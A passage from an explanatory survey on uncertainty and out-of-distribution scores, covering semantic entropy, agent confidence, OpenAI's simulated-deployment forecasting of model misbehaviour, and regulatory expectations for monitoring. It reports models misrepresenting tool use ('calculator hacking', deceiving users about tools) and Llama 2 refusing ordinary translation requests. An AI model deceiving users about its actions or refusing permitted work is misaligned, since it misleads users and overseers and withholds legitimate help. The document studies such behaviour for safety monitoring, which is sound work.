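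FIPER's two real tasks don't test transfer from simulation either, because Römer and colleagues set the thresholds for each with successful runs on the real robot. Using FIPER for a new task would require collecting such runs first. The results with the rope and the chair suggest that ten runs may be enough for a useful monitor, though not for a strong guarantee.

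## Language models

Both kinds of score are harder to define for a large language model than for an image classifier. An OOD score measures how far an input is from the training data, but developers train these models on trillions of words of text and often don't disclose which text they used. An uncertainty score has to allow for the many different sentences that can answer the same question correctly. Many language models also work as *agents*, which search the web, run programs or edit files over dozens of steps, so the score for a single answer may not indicate whether the whole task will succeed.

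### Distance between texts

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, avoided the first problem by fine-tuning a model on a narrow dataset and measuring distance from that. Their main model wrote one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. They calculated the score in three steps:

1. Average the model's last-layer vectors over all the tokens in a text. The result is the text's *embedding*. The input and the output each have one.
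2. Fit a mean and covariance matrix to the embeddings of 10,000 BBC training examples, and another pair to those of general web text.
3. Subtract the new text's Mahalanobis distance to the web text from its distance to the BBC examples. A negative score means that the text is more like the BBC examples.

With output embeddings, this distance distinguished unfamiliar CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC articles with an AUROC of 0.958. The usual alternative is *perplexity*, which is calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. If these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the average of −ln p is 0.34 and the perplexity is e^0.34 ≈ 1.4. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.424, so the model tended to be more confident on the unfamiliar articles. The model's summaries of CNN articles included the sentence "All images are copyrighted".

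People rated 100 summaries from each of four sources as a test of whether distance also identifies bad summaries. The table gives Kendall's tau between each score and the ratings, with signs set so that higher is better.

| Score | BBC articles only | All four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Distance of the input | 0.015 | 0.336 |
| Distance of the output | 0.053 | 0.385 |
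| Perplexity and output distance | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Distance was practically useless for telling good summaries of BBC articles from bad ones. It did well on the mixed data because it identified the source, and the model summarised some sources worse than others. Perplexity had the opposite weakness, and its correlation with quality fell to 0.068 on chat dialogues. This explains why combining the two measures worked best on the mixed data.

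Ren and colleagues also tested a translation model on legal texts from a different collection. The distance score rated these texts as more familiar than the model's own test data, with an AUROC below 0.4. This rating was arguably correct, although it failed to identify the texts as coming from a different collection, because they shared much of their vocabulary with the training data and the model translated them well.

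It's unclear how to apply this method to a general-purpose chatbot. Ren and colleagues used web text for contrast, and developers train chatbots on similar text, so few requests would be far from it in any obvious sense.

### Token probability and semantic entropy

Scores based on token probabilities need no training data, but they don't separate uncertainty about the answer from uncertainty about the wording. If a model divides its probability evenly between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", the score indicates uncertainty even though all three responses give the same answer.

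In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) calculate entropy over the meanings of a model's answers. They ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. A second language model then compares the answers in pairs, and two answers are grouped together if each implies the other. *Semantic entropy* is the entropy of the distribution over these groups.

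One of their example questions asks for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The correct answer is a mutated protein called KRAS G12C. Suppose the ten answers, all in different words, fall into three groups:

| Meaning | Answers | Share p | −p log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 6 | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.52 |
| EGFR | 1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |

The semantic entropy is about 1.3 bits. If every wording counted as a separate answer, the entropy would be log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, even if all ten answers meant KRAS G12C. Semantic entropy would be 0 in that case, but it would also be 0 if all ten meant KRAS G12D, the wrong answer.

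This version of the formula counts answers, so it works even if the developer hides the token probabilities. It performed similarly to the standard version, which weights answers by their probability. The grouping can go wrong. In one case, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about the launch of a television service, which made the score misleadingly high.

Across 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy. The models, including Llama 2 and Falcon, are now old. The researchers removed the background passages that normally accompany some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given the passages.

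Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for *confabulations*, errors that are arbitrary, meaning another attempt may produce a different answer. They say it doesn't address errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training data.

### *Look Before You Leap*

*Look Before You Leap* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2023), which shares some authors with the 2022 study of whole AI systems, compares twelve uncertainty scores on language models. Eight general models answered questions, summarised news and translated between French and English, and seven models wrote programs. The study leaves out distance scores because the researchers had no access to the training data. A later version includes GPT-4o.

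Four of the scores use the token probabilities from a single answer. The other eight are versions of VR and VRO, the measures of disagreement from the earlier study. Dropout requires access to the network's internals, so the researchers varied the answers in other ways. For two scores they ran the model five times with some randomness, and for six they replaced one token of its answer and let it continue from there.

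On the language tasks, the researchers measured quality by how close the model's text was in meaning to a reference answer. The ideal correlation between uncertainty and quality is −1. Estimating uncertainty from repeated runs gave the strongest correlation in 21 of 32 combinations of model and task, but the correlation was stronger than −0.6 in only three of them. The table shows VRO from repeated runs for three of the models.

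| Task | Gemma 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | −0.49 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Questions needing long explanations | −0.10 | −0.22 | −0.15 |
| Questions from web searches | −0.14 | −0.43 | −0.13 |
| Translation | −0.77 | −0.23 | −0.54 |

The GPT models answered only 100 examples per task, so correlations weaker than about 0.2 could be due to chance. Huang and colleagues conclude that the scores are of limited use for models that are very good or very bad, because the quality of their answers varies too little.

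When the researchers replaced tokens in news summaries by the model Phi-3, some uncertainty scores were higher for better summaries, the opposite of what was expected, with correlations of up to 0.67. The researchers suspect that some models failed to follow the instruction to summarise and instead continued the article, in much the same way after every change.

The model's instructions also strongly affected the results. Llama 2 initially ran with its developer's standard introduction, which tells it to be helpful, respectful and honest. It sometimes refused to translate, or opened with a polite greeting unrelated to the text. After the researchers removed the introduction, the strongest correlation for translation went from −0.19 to −0.75. A company that changes its chatbot's instructions may therefore need to retest its uncertainty score.

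Huang and colleagues tested whether the scores could separate fully correct programs from the rest. The highest AUROC was 0.909, for GPT-4o mini on a set called HumanEval, but it rests on very little data. Allowing for rounding, all of that model's published values on this set are whole or half multiples of 1/175. That fits a sample of 35 correct programs and 5 faulty ones, which form 175 pairs, with a tie counting as half. For GPT-3.5, the best of the twelve scores reached only 0.667 on HumanEval and 0.628 on a second set. On the second set, 40% of GPT-3.5's faulty programs were partly right, passing at least one test, compared with 27% of GPT-4o's. Huang and colleagues conclude that the scores are better at finding blatant errors than subtle ones.

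### Errors that every sample repeats

Newer work focuses on the weakness Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that semantic entropy rates a wrong answer as reliable if every sample repeats it, and that language models tend to repeat wrong answers this way. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites a study that drew fifteen answers per question and analyzed repeated and varying errors separately. Semantic entropy detected varying errors with an AUROC of 0.88, but errors repeated in every sample with an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance. Repeated errors were at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones.

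The same paper reports results by Ding (2026) for GPT-4.1 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. When more than 80% of the model's answers to a question agreed, it was wrong 48% of the time. The exact figure is uncertain because students collected the data during a course and didn't record which version of the model they used.

Other tests found the same weakness where models are confidently wrong:

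- *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58, while classifiers trained on the model's internal features reached 0.77 to 0.92.
- *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers that the model gave with at least 95% confidence. Agreement between samples was close to useless for finding the wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B. The entropy of the token probabilities did better, at 0.686 and 0.732, and requires only one run.
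- *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) studied false claims that follow directly from an earlier false claim. In four Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the follow-on claims than on the first one. A model that has invented a university for someone may then be quite consistent about what the person studied there.

Uncertainty scores still find many ordinary errors. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) retested semantic entropy on Falcon-7B-Instruct, one of the models Farquhar used, and obtained AUROCs of 0.665 to 0.831 on five question sets. *Lost in Stories* (2026) looked for contradictions in long stories written by language models. Average token entropy was higher in the passages with contradictions than in the whole text, by 12% for one model and 19% for another.

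The results also depend on the questions. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.70 for semantic entropy in one set of results and 0.46 in another. In the second set, the error rate averaged about 98% over the risk–coverage curve, so there were hardly any right answers to distinguish from the wrong ones.

Sampling settings can also affect measured uncertainty. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a small Qwen model answered a multiple-choice question with "D" and a token entropy of zero, while five samples produced D, A, B, D and C, a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. The paper concludes that semantic entropy reveals uncertainty that token entropy misses. But a model that is practically certain to write "D" can't produce four different answers in five tries under the same conditions. The settings or the prompt must have changed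 between the two measurements, and that change may account for part of the semantic entropy.

Many of these experiments use small models that anyone can download, partly because companies often withhold the token probabilities of their largest ones. The most recent models appear mainly in research on agents.

### Agents

Suppose an agent needs ten correct steps to complete a task, and each step has a 95% chance of being right. If errors are independent, the agent succeeds about 60% of the time. If all the errors fall in the same runs, it succeeds 95% of the time. In both cases, 95% confidence at each step is perfectly calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) shows formally that calibration at each step does not determine how often the whole task succeeds, and finds that errors in real runs depend on one another. In tests of four models on tasks of up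 to 50 steps, an agent's stated confidence did not consistently predict errors better than the step number alone. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps.

An uncertainty score that identifies wrong answers at the end of a task may be of little use halfway through. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, gave five models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, difficult research questions that required up to 80 searches and page visits. Each model stated its confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. Confidence at the final step separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the scores they tracked had an AUROC above 0.60, and after 90% of the steps none reached 0.70. Combining several scores didn't help.

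Li and colleagues attribute this to how often agents change direction. On one set of questions, agents did so at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average. If an agent is 70% confident in a line of search and then abandons it, that confidence does not indicate whether its final answer is right. In one experiment, restarting runs that ended with low confidence worked better than intervening partway. Restarting suits research questions, where a person can discard a bad answer. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) covers agents that make bookings, change databases or issue irreversible commands, for which a warning at the final step comes too late.

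Semantic entropy also worked fairly well at the end of a run. The version that counts answers had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.84 for the two models tested. But it required eight complete runs of each task, and the agent's stated confidence was usually better.

Stated confidence is unreliable on some kinds of tasks. In *From Sequence to Structure* (2026), neither stated confidence nor the probability of the generated text predicted which long tasks would fail. In failed runs, the step with the highest estimated risk was often one where the agent repeated itself without making progress, which a model can do with high confidence. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that, across twelve models, stated confidence was close to chance for long answers about images.

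These studies test uncertainty, not distance from the training data. Li and colleagues define failure as a wrong answer on a benchmark. A brief search found no study that links uncertainty or distance scores to recorded incidents involving agents.

### Misbehaviour and simulated deployment

A model can also break a rule with full confidence on a familiar request. In what OpenAI calls *calculator hacking*, a model uses its web browser to do a calculation but behaves as if it had searched for information. The request is ordinary, and the answer may be correct and the same every time. The distance score would then be low, and semantic entropy would be zero. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases, saying that their method doesn't address training that systematically produces dangerous behaviour.

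Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take a more direct approach. They work at OpenAI and have access to past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow the company to use their data. Instead of scoring how unusual a conversation is, they test what a new model does with it:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep everything up to each message and delete the rest.
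2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have another model check each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same checks to real conversations and compare the rates.

The researchers tracked 20 categories, including hateful content and deceiving the user about tools, across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcome, and even for those they used a method they had improved after the model's release.

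Across the 60 pairs of category and release, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. In the 27 pairs involving forbidden content that the paper reports in full, the actual rate had a correlation of about 0.89 with the forecast and about 0.83 with the previous model's rate. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was in 11 of 20 categories, and the team's statistical test did not support the claim that the forecast was better overall.

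Forecasts are more useful when behaviour changes, and simulation did well in those cases. When a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Thirteen of these cases allowed a comparison with OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before. Simulation was right in 12 of them and the usual test in 7. Three of the usual test's six misses concerned extremist content, where every model had a perfect score on that test, so it couldn't predict any change.

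The largest forecast error for GPT-5.4 was in calculator hacking. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Williams and colleagues then separated two sources of error. To measure the effect of distribution shift, they ran GPT-5.4 on old conversations with GPT-5.2 and on new conversations with GPT-5.4, and compared the rates of misbehaviour. To measure the effect of the simulation, they compared the simulated replies to the new conversations with GPT-5.4's real ones. The largest errors came mainly from the simulation, which differed from the real product in how it generated replies and perhaps in how tools such as the browser responded. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

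This comparison measures how much a shift changes behaviour, which a distance score can't do. But it requires conversations from after the release, so it can't provide a warning in advance. The shift was fairly small, since both sets of conversations came from the same product within a few months. When the researchers used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. They warn that the results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what models can do.

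Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and websites that may have changed since the original conversation. For coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff, the researchers had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They then showed a model a real run and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and other records, this rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

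The same automated checks produce both the method's forecast and the "actual" rate, so if they miss a kind of deception, the two numbers can agree and both be too low. The method is also likely to miss rare catastrophic failures. If one happens every 10 million conversations on average, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing any.

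## From a score to an estimate of risk

A simulated deployment produces a rate, such as 1.7 cases of misbehaviour per 100,000 replies, but an OOD or uncertainty score, such as a Mahalanobis distance of 31 or a semantic entropy of 1.3 bits, isn't a probability of failure. Risk also depends on severity, since the EU's AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024, *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*).

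### Fitting scores to failures

To turn scores into probabilities, engineers need labelled failures. They collect cases from the place where the system will work, find out which outputs were wrong, and count the failures at each level of the score. Suppose a hospital does this for 2,000 scans:

| Uncertainty score | Scans | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,500 | 15 | 1% |
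| 0.2 to 0.5 | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Above 0.5 | 100 | 20 | 20% |

A new scan with a score of 0.6 then has an estimated 20% chance of failure. Because the top band contains only 100 scans, the true figure could plausibly be from 13% to 29%. Fitting a smooth curve makes better use of scarce labels than dividing the scores into bands. The usual choice is a logistic curve, ln[p/(1 − p)] = a + b × score, where p is the probability of failure. It assumes that equal increases in the score multiply the odds of failure by the same factor.

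Some scores, such as OmniPilot's confidence labels, may not rise steadily with error. Others carry almost no information about error in some settings. For summaries of BBC articles, for example, a curve fitted to Ren and colleagues' distance scores would be nearly flat, so every summary would get about the same probability of being bad.

The labels have to come from the setting where the system is used, because the same score can indicate a different level of risk elsewhere. For instance, the steering networks that Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella tested had different levels of uncertainty in the simulator and on the small physical car. A fitted curve can also go out of date, and checking the inputs alone won't always reveal this.

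The fitting needs many labelled cases when failures are rare. If 1 case in 1,000 fails, 10,000 labelled cases contain about ten failures, too few to divide between several bands. Even showing with 95% confidence that the overall failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 labelled cases with no failures.

### Rare failures and false alarms

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm for 90% of failures and for 5% of correct outputs, and 1 case in 1,000 fails. In 100,000 cases there are 100 failures, of which the monitor catches 90. It also raises 4,995 false alarms, which is 5% of the 99,900 correct outputs. Only 90 of its 5,085 alarms, or 1.8%, are for actual failures.

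In general, if π is the failure rate, s the share of failures caught and f the false alarm rate,

P(failure | alarm) = πs / [πs + (1 − π)f].

The same monitor looks very different at other failure rates:

| Failure rate | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.18% |

When the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, an alarm still raises the probability of failure almost eighteenfold, from 0.1% to 1.8%, and having no alarm lowers it to about 0.01%. But the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09% for half the alarms to be right.

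One reason to distrust precision figures from benchmarks is that researchers need failures to study, so they choose conditions that produce many. One of the robots in the FIPER experiments failed in 60% of its runs even in familiar conditions. If a monitor with excellent precision on that robot were used on a system that seldom fails, nearly all of its alarms could be false.

A fitted curve has the same problem, but engineers can correct it if they know the new failure rate. Suppose 10% of the labelled cases were failures, and an alarm meant a 67% chance of failure, or odds of 2 to 1. In use, the odds of failure before any alarm are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 9, which is 111 times lower. The odds after an alarm are also 111 times lower, about 0.018 to 1, or a 1.8% chance of failure. The correction assumes that scores are distributed as before among failures and among correct outputs. This is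 the label shift assumption, with "failure" and "success" as the classes. If the system starts to fail in a new way that leaves its scores low, the correction gives the wrong answer.

### Equal scores, unequal harm

Suppose a speech recogniser transcribes two doctors' notes and gives the same uncertainty score to one word in each. In one note the choice is between "a" and "the", and in the other it is between "fifteen" and "fifty" milligrams. The two words may be equally likely to be wrong, but only the error in the dose could cause an overdose.

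Zanotti and colleagues borrow a finer division of risk from disaster planning. *Hazard* is the source of harm, with its probability and magnitude. *Exposure* is the number of people and things it could reach, and *vulnerability* is how easily it would hurt them. A recommender system on a large platform may be a mild hazard with very high exposure. A care robot may reach few people, but they may all be highly vulnerable because they are frail. OOD and uncertainty scores can help estimate at most the probability part of hazard. Estimating the rest requires knowing where the system is used and who depends on it.

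Safety engineers get this knowledge from hazard and risk analysis, which the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists among the field's basic tools, along with redundancy, verification and real-time monitoring. The analysis can underrate a component's risk. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has a category called QM ("quality management") for parts judged to need no special safety measures. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) uses case studies to argue that faults in AI perception components rated QM can still have critical consequences. Engineers who gave such a component a lenient alarm threshold because of its rating would repeat the mistake.

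### A threshold set by costs

Once each case has a probability of failure p, the alarm threshold is a matter of costs. Let m be the cost of a missed failure and r the cost of a needless rejection. Rejecting is cheaper on average when p × m is greater than (1 − p) × r, which means when

p > r / (m + r).

If a needless review costs £20 of a doctor's time and a missed failure costs £10,000, the threshold for acting on an alarm is 20/10,020, or 0.2%. The alarms in the example, with a 1.8% chance of failure, are then worth acting on even though 98% of them are false. If a missed failure costs only £500, the threshold is 3.8% and the same alarms aren't worth acting on.

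The table compares three settings of an imaginary monitor over 100,000 cases with 100 failures. A needless review costs £20 throughout.

| Setting | Failures caught | False alarm rate | Total cost if a miss costs £500 | If a miss costs £10,000 | If a miss costs £100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0% | 0% | £50,000 | £1,000,000 | £10,000,000 |
| Few alarms | 60% | 1% | £40,000 | £420,000 | £4,020,000 |
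| Medium | 90% | 5% | £105,000 | £200,000 | £1,100,000 |
| Many alarms | 98% | 20% | £401,000 | £420,000 | £600,000 |

Each setting has the lowest cost in one of the three columns. When failures cost little, the medium setting costs twice as much as having no monitor. The common practice of letting 95% of familiar inputs pass fixes the false alarm rate regardless of either cost. A system whose errors differ greatly in severity, like the dictation software, needs different thresholds for different outputs.

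The calculation assumes that reviewers correct every real failure that is flagged. If they miss one in five, the cost of the medium setting in the middle column rises from £200,000 to £380,000. Reviewers may well become careless when only one alarm in 56 is a real failure.

Rejection can also be dangerous. A car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind, and Waymo's requests for human confirmation added to the congestion in the San Francisco blackout. The International Organization for Standardization treated false alarms as a safety question in ISO (2019), a forerunner of its current standard on driving functions. The 2019 document has an annex on how to define an acceptable false alarm rate for automatic emergency braking.

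### Failures that rejection hides

If a car brakes in response to an alarm and no crash follows, nobody can tell whether the alarm prevented a crash or was unnecessary. Similarly, a bank that refuses a loan because its model's uncertainty is high never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. The driving studies avoided this problem by leaving the monitor disconnected from the car, but in real use the monitor's alarms have to trigger a response.

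A hospital is in a better position because when a doctor reads a rejected scan, staff can compare the reading with the output the system withheld, if the system stored it. The doctor can also be wrong, and the output may sway their reading if it is on the screen.

Any missing outcomes are those of the worst-scored cases, so new labels improve the fitted curve at low scores but leave it untested at high ones, where the alarms are. One remedy is to accept a small random share of the cases that the monitor would reject. In the running example, accepting 5% of the 5,085 rejected cases gives about 254 outcomes, including four or five failures. Chance could easily make that one or nine, so the measured precision could be anywhere from 0.4% to 3.5%. At £10,000 each, the failures would cost about £45,000. Nobody should run this experiment in a car or an intensive care unit. If another safeguard is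 already in place, a safer option is a trial period in which staff record the alarms but don't act on them.

Missed failures are even harder to count. The monitor accepts 94,915 cases, about ten of which are failures. A random audit of 1,000 accepted cases has about a 10% chance of finding any of them.

Some failures also go unnoticed because of how people use a system. In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns that users may be less likely to notice a change in performance when a device is part of a highly automated process. The same applies when a device gives a prognosis, because the professional who later sees the patient's outcome may not be the one who used the device.

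### Uncertainty without a probability

The discussion so far assumes that there is a probability of failure to estimate. Zanotti and colleagues argue that for some AI systems there is no meaningful way to assign one. Their concern is *severe uncertainty*, in which people may be able to list the possible outcomes but not say how probable they are. With a fair die, by contrast, both are known. Zanotti and colleagues accept that risk assessment can use imprecise probabilities, such as a range of 13% to 29%.

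Zanotti and colleagues' main example is general-purpose AI, such as large language models. To estimate its risk, someone would have to identify the possible malfunctions and misuses, assign a probability to each, and know who is exposed and how vulnerable they are. But people can use these models in ways that nobody designed or tested them for, and the software is mostly proprietary, which makes malfunctions harder to predict. Some misuses are easy to foresee, such as somebody trying to make a model that can write code produce malware. But Zanotti and colleagues see no clear way to assign a probability to this before large-scale deployment.

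The argument is strongest for misuse and new applications, and weaker for behaviour that developers can sample. Williams and colleagues, for example, forecast rates of misbehaviour before a release, although one forecast was far too low. Their method measures how often a model misbehaves, not how much harm follows.

People can use the scores to decide which outputs to review, even if they don't know how likely each one is to be wrong or how often the system fails overall. If a company's staff can read only 500 of 10,000 replies, they should read the 500 with the worst scores, as long as those contain more errors than a random 500 would.

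The ranking needn't be complete either. If reply A has a worse score than reply B, and an error in A would also do more harm, a reviewer should read A first, whatever the exact probabilities are. If A has the worse score but an error in B would do more harm, the two replies are left unranked, and the reviewer has to use judgement.

The reply is reasonable, but it depends on evidence that the score ranks failures better than chance, and getting that evidence again requires labelled failures. Semantic entropy did slightly worse than chance on errors that a model repeated in every sample. Nobody has labelled examples of a kind of misuse that nobody has foreseen, so the score can't be tested on it. A ranking also can't show whether a system is safe enough to release, because it doesn't give the failure rate, which could be one in ten or one in a million.

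### What official texts ask for

Regulators and standards bodies increasingly expect developers to monitor AI systems in use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to asking for distribution shift and uncertainty scores, while the EU AI Act and the FDA don't specify which measure to use.

ISO (2022) is the current version of ISO 21448, the standard for road vehicles on the "safety of the intended functionality", which means the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that is badly specified or doesn't perform well enough. An example of such a system is a camera system that fails to recognise a pedestrian although no part is broken. The standard provides a framework for arguing that a vehicle function is safe, with guidance on design, verification, validation and activities during operation. According to ISO, it also covers evaluating the residual risk from unknown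 hazardous scenarios and resolving problems found during use. A distance score could help find such scenarios on the road, but it doesn't measure the remaining risk, which is the standard's subject. Fraunhofer IKS (2025), a German research institute, considers that ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 don't fully address AI-specific issues, and covers out-of-distribution (OOD) detection in its own recommendations.

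The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* sets out the EU AI Act's rules on post-market monitoring, as amended in July 2026. Providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime to check whether it still complies with the Act. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The article does not specify a score for distribution shift or model uncertainty. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance and a template for monitoring plans, which may provide more detail.

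The US FDA's draft guidance on medical devices lists shifts in input data among the things a monitoring plan may cover, along with changes in patients, disease prevalence and users' behaviour. Manufacturers can offer such a plan as part of their case that a device's risks are under control. But FDA also notes that the causes of changed performance don't always raise concerns about patient harm. The hospital monitoring studies found the same distinction between shift and harmful shift. FDA asks manufacturers to consider how drift affects safety and effectiveness, which a drift alarm alone can't show.

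The draft isn't binding. FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for devices that reach the market through the 510(k) route, which is based on similarity to an existing device, but it may make one a condition of approval for riskier devices. A brief search found no final version of the draft, though MedTech Dive reports that FDA's device centre plans to issue one.

According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA has also suggested judging the risk of these devices on two scales: how far a device acts on its own, and how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. An uncertainty score measures neither. FDA's discussion paper sets no requirements (National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

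**Aviation.** The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA says that it isn't yet definitive guidance, but it shows applicants what the agency is likely to expect:

- The system should be able to indicate how confident it is in its output, based on measurements or on a quantified uncertainty, and to monitor whether that confidence stays within specified limits.
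- It should monitor whether its inputs stay within the *operational design domain*, the conditions for which its designers specified its performance. For complex inputs such as images, EASA suggests an OOD detector as one possible technique.
- It should record the results of this monitoring, which would help investigators to check the alarms later.

The design domain can include conditions that are missing from the training data. If the domain includes landings in snow but the training images contain none, a snowy runway is inside the domain but out-of-distribution. EASA classes this gap as epistemic uncertainty and wants developers to close it during training and testing, before the system flies.

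EASA treats the scores as safeguards within a design and relies on other evidence to show that failures are rare enough. Where a safety assessment needs numbers, the applicant should use performance metrics to give a conservative estimate of the probability of each kind of failure. One suggested method takes the model's error on known data and adds a margin for how much worse it may do on new data. EASA cautions that such errors are averages, and acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis remains challenging. For now, it will not accept machine learning in components with the two highest assurance levels for aircraft systems, where a failure would be most serious.

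EASA has since proposed detailed specifications in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and published a third issue of the concept paper for comment. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the agency is still working out how to apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.
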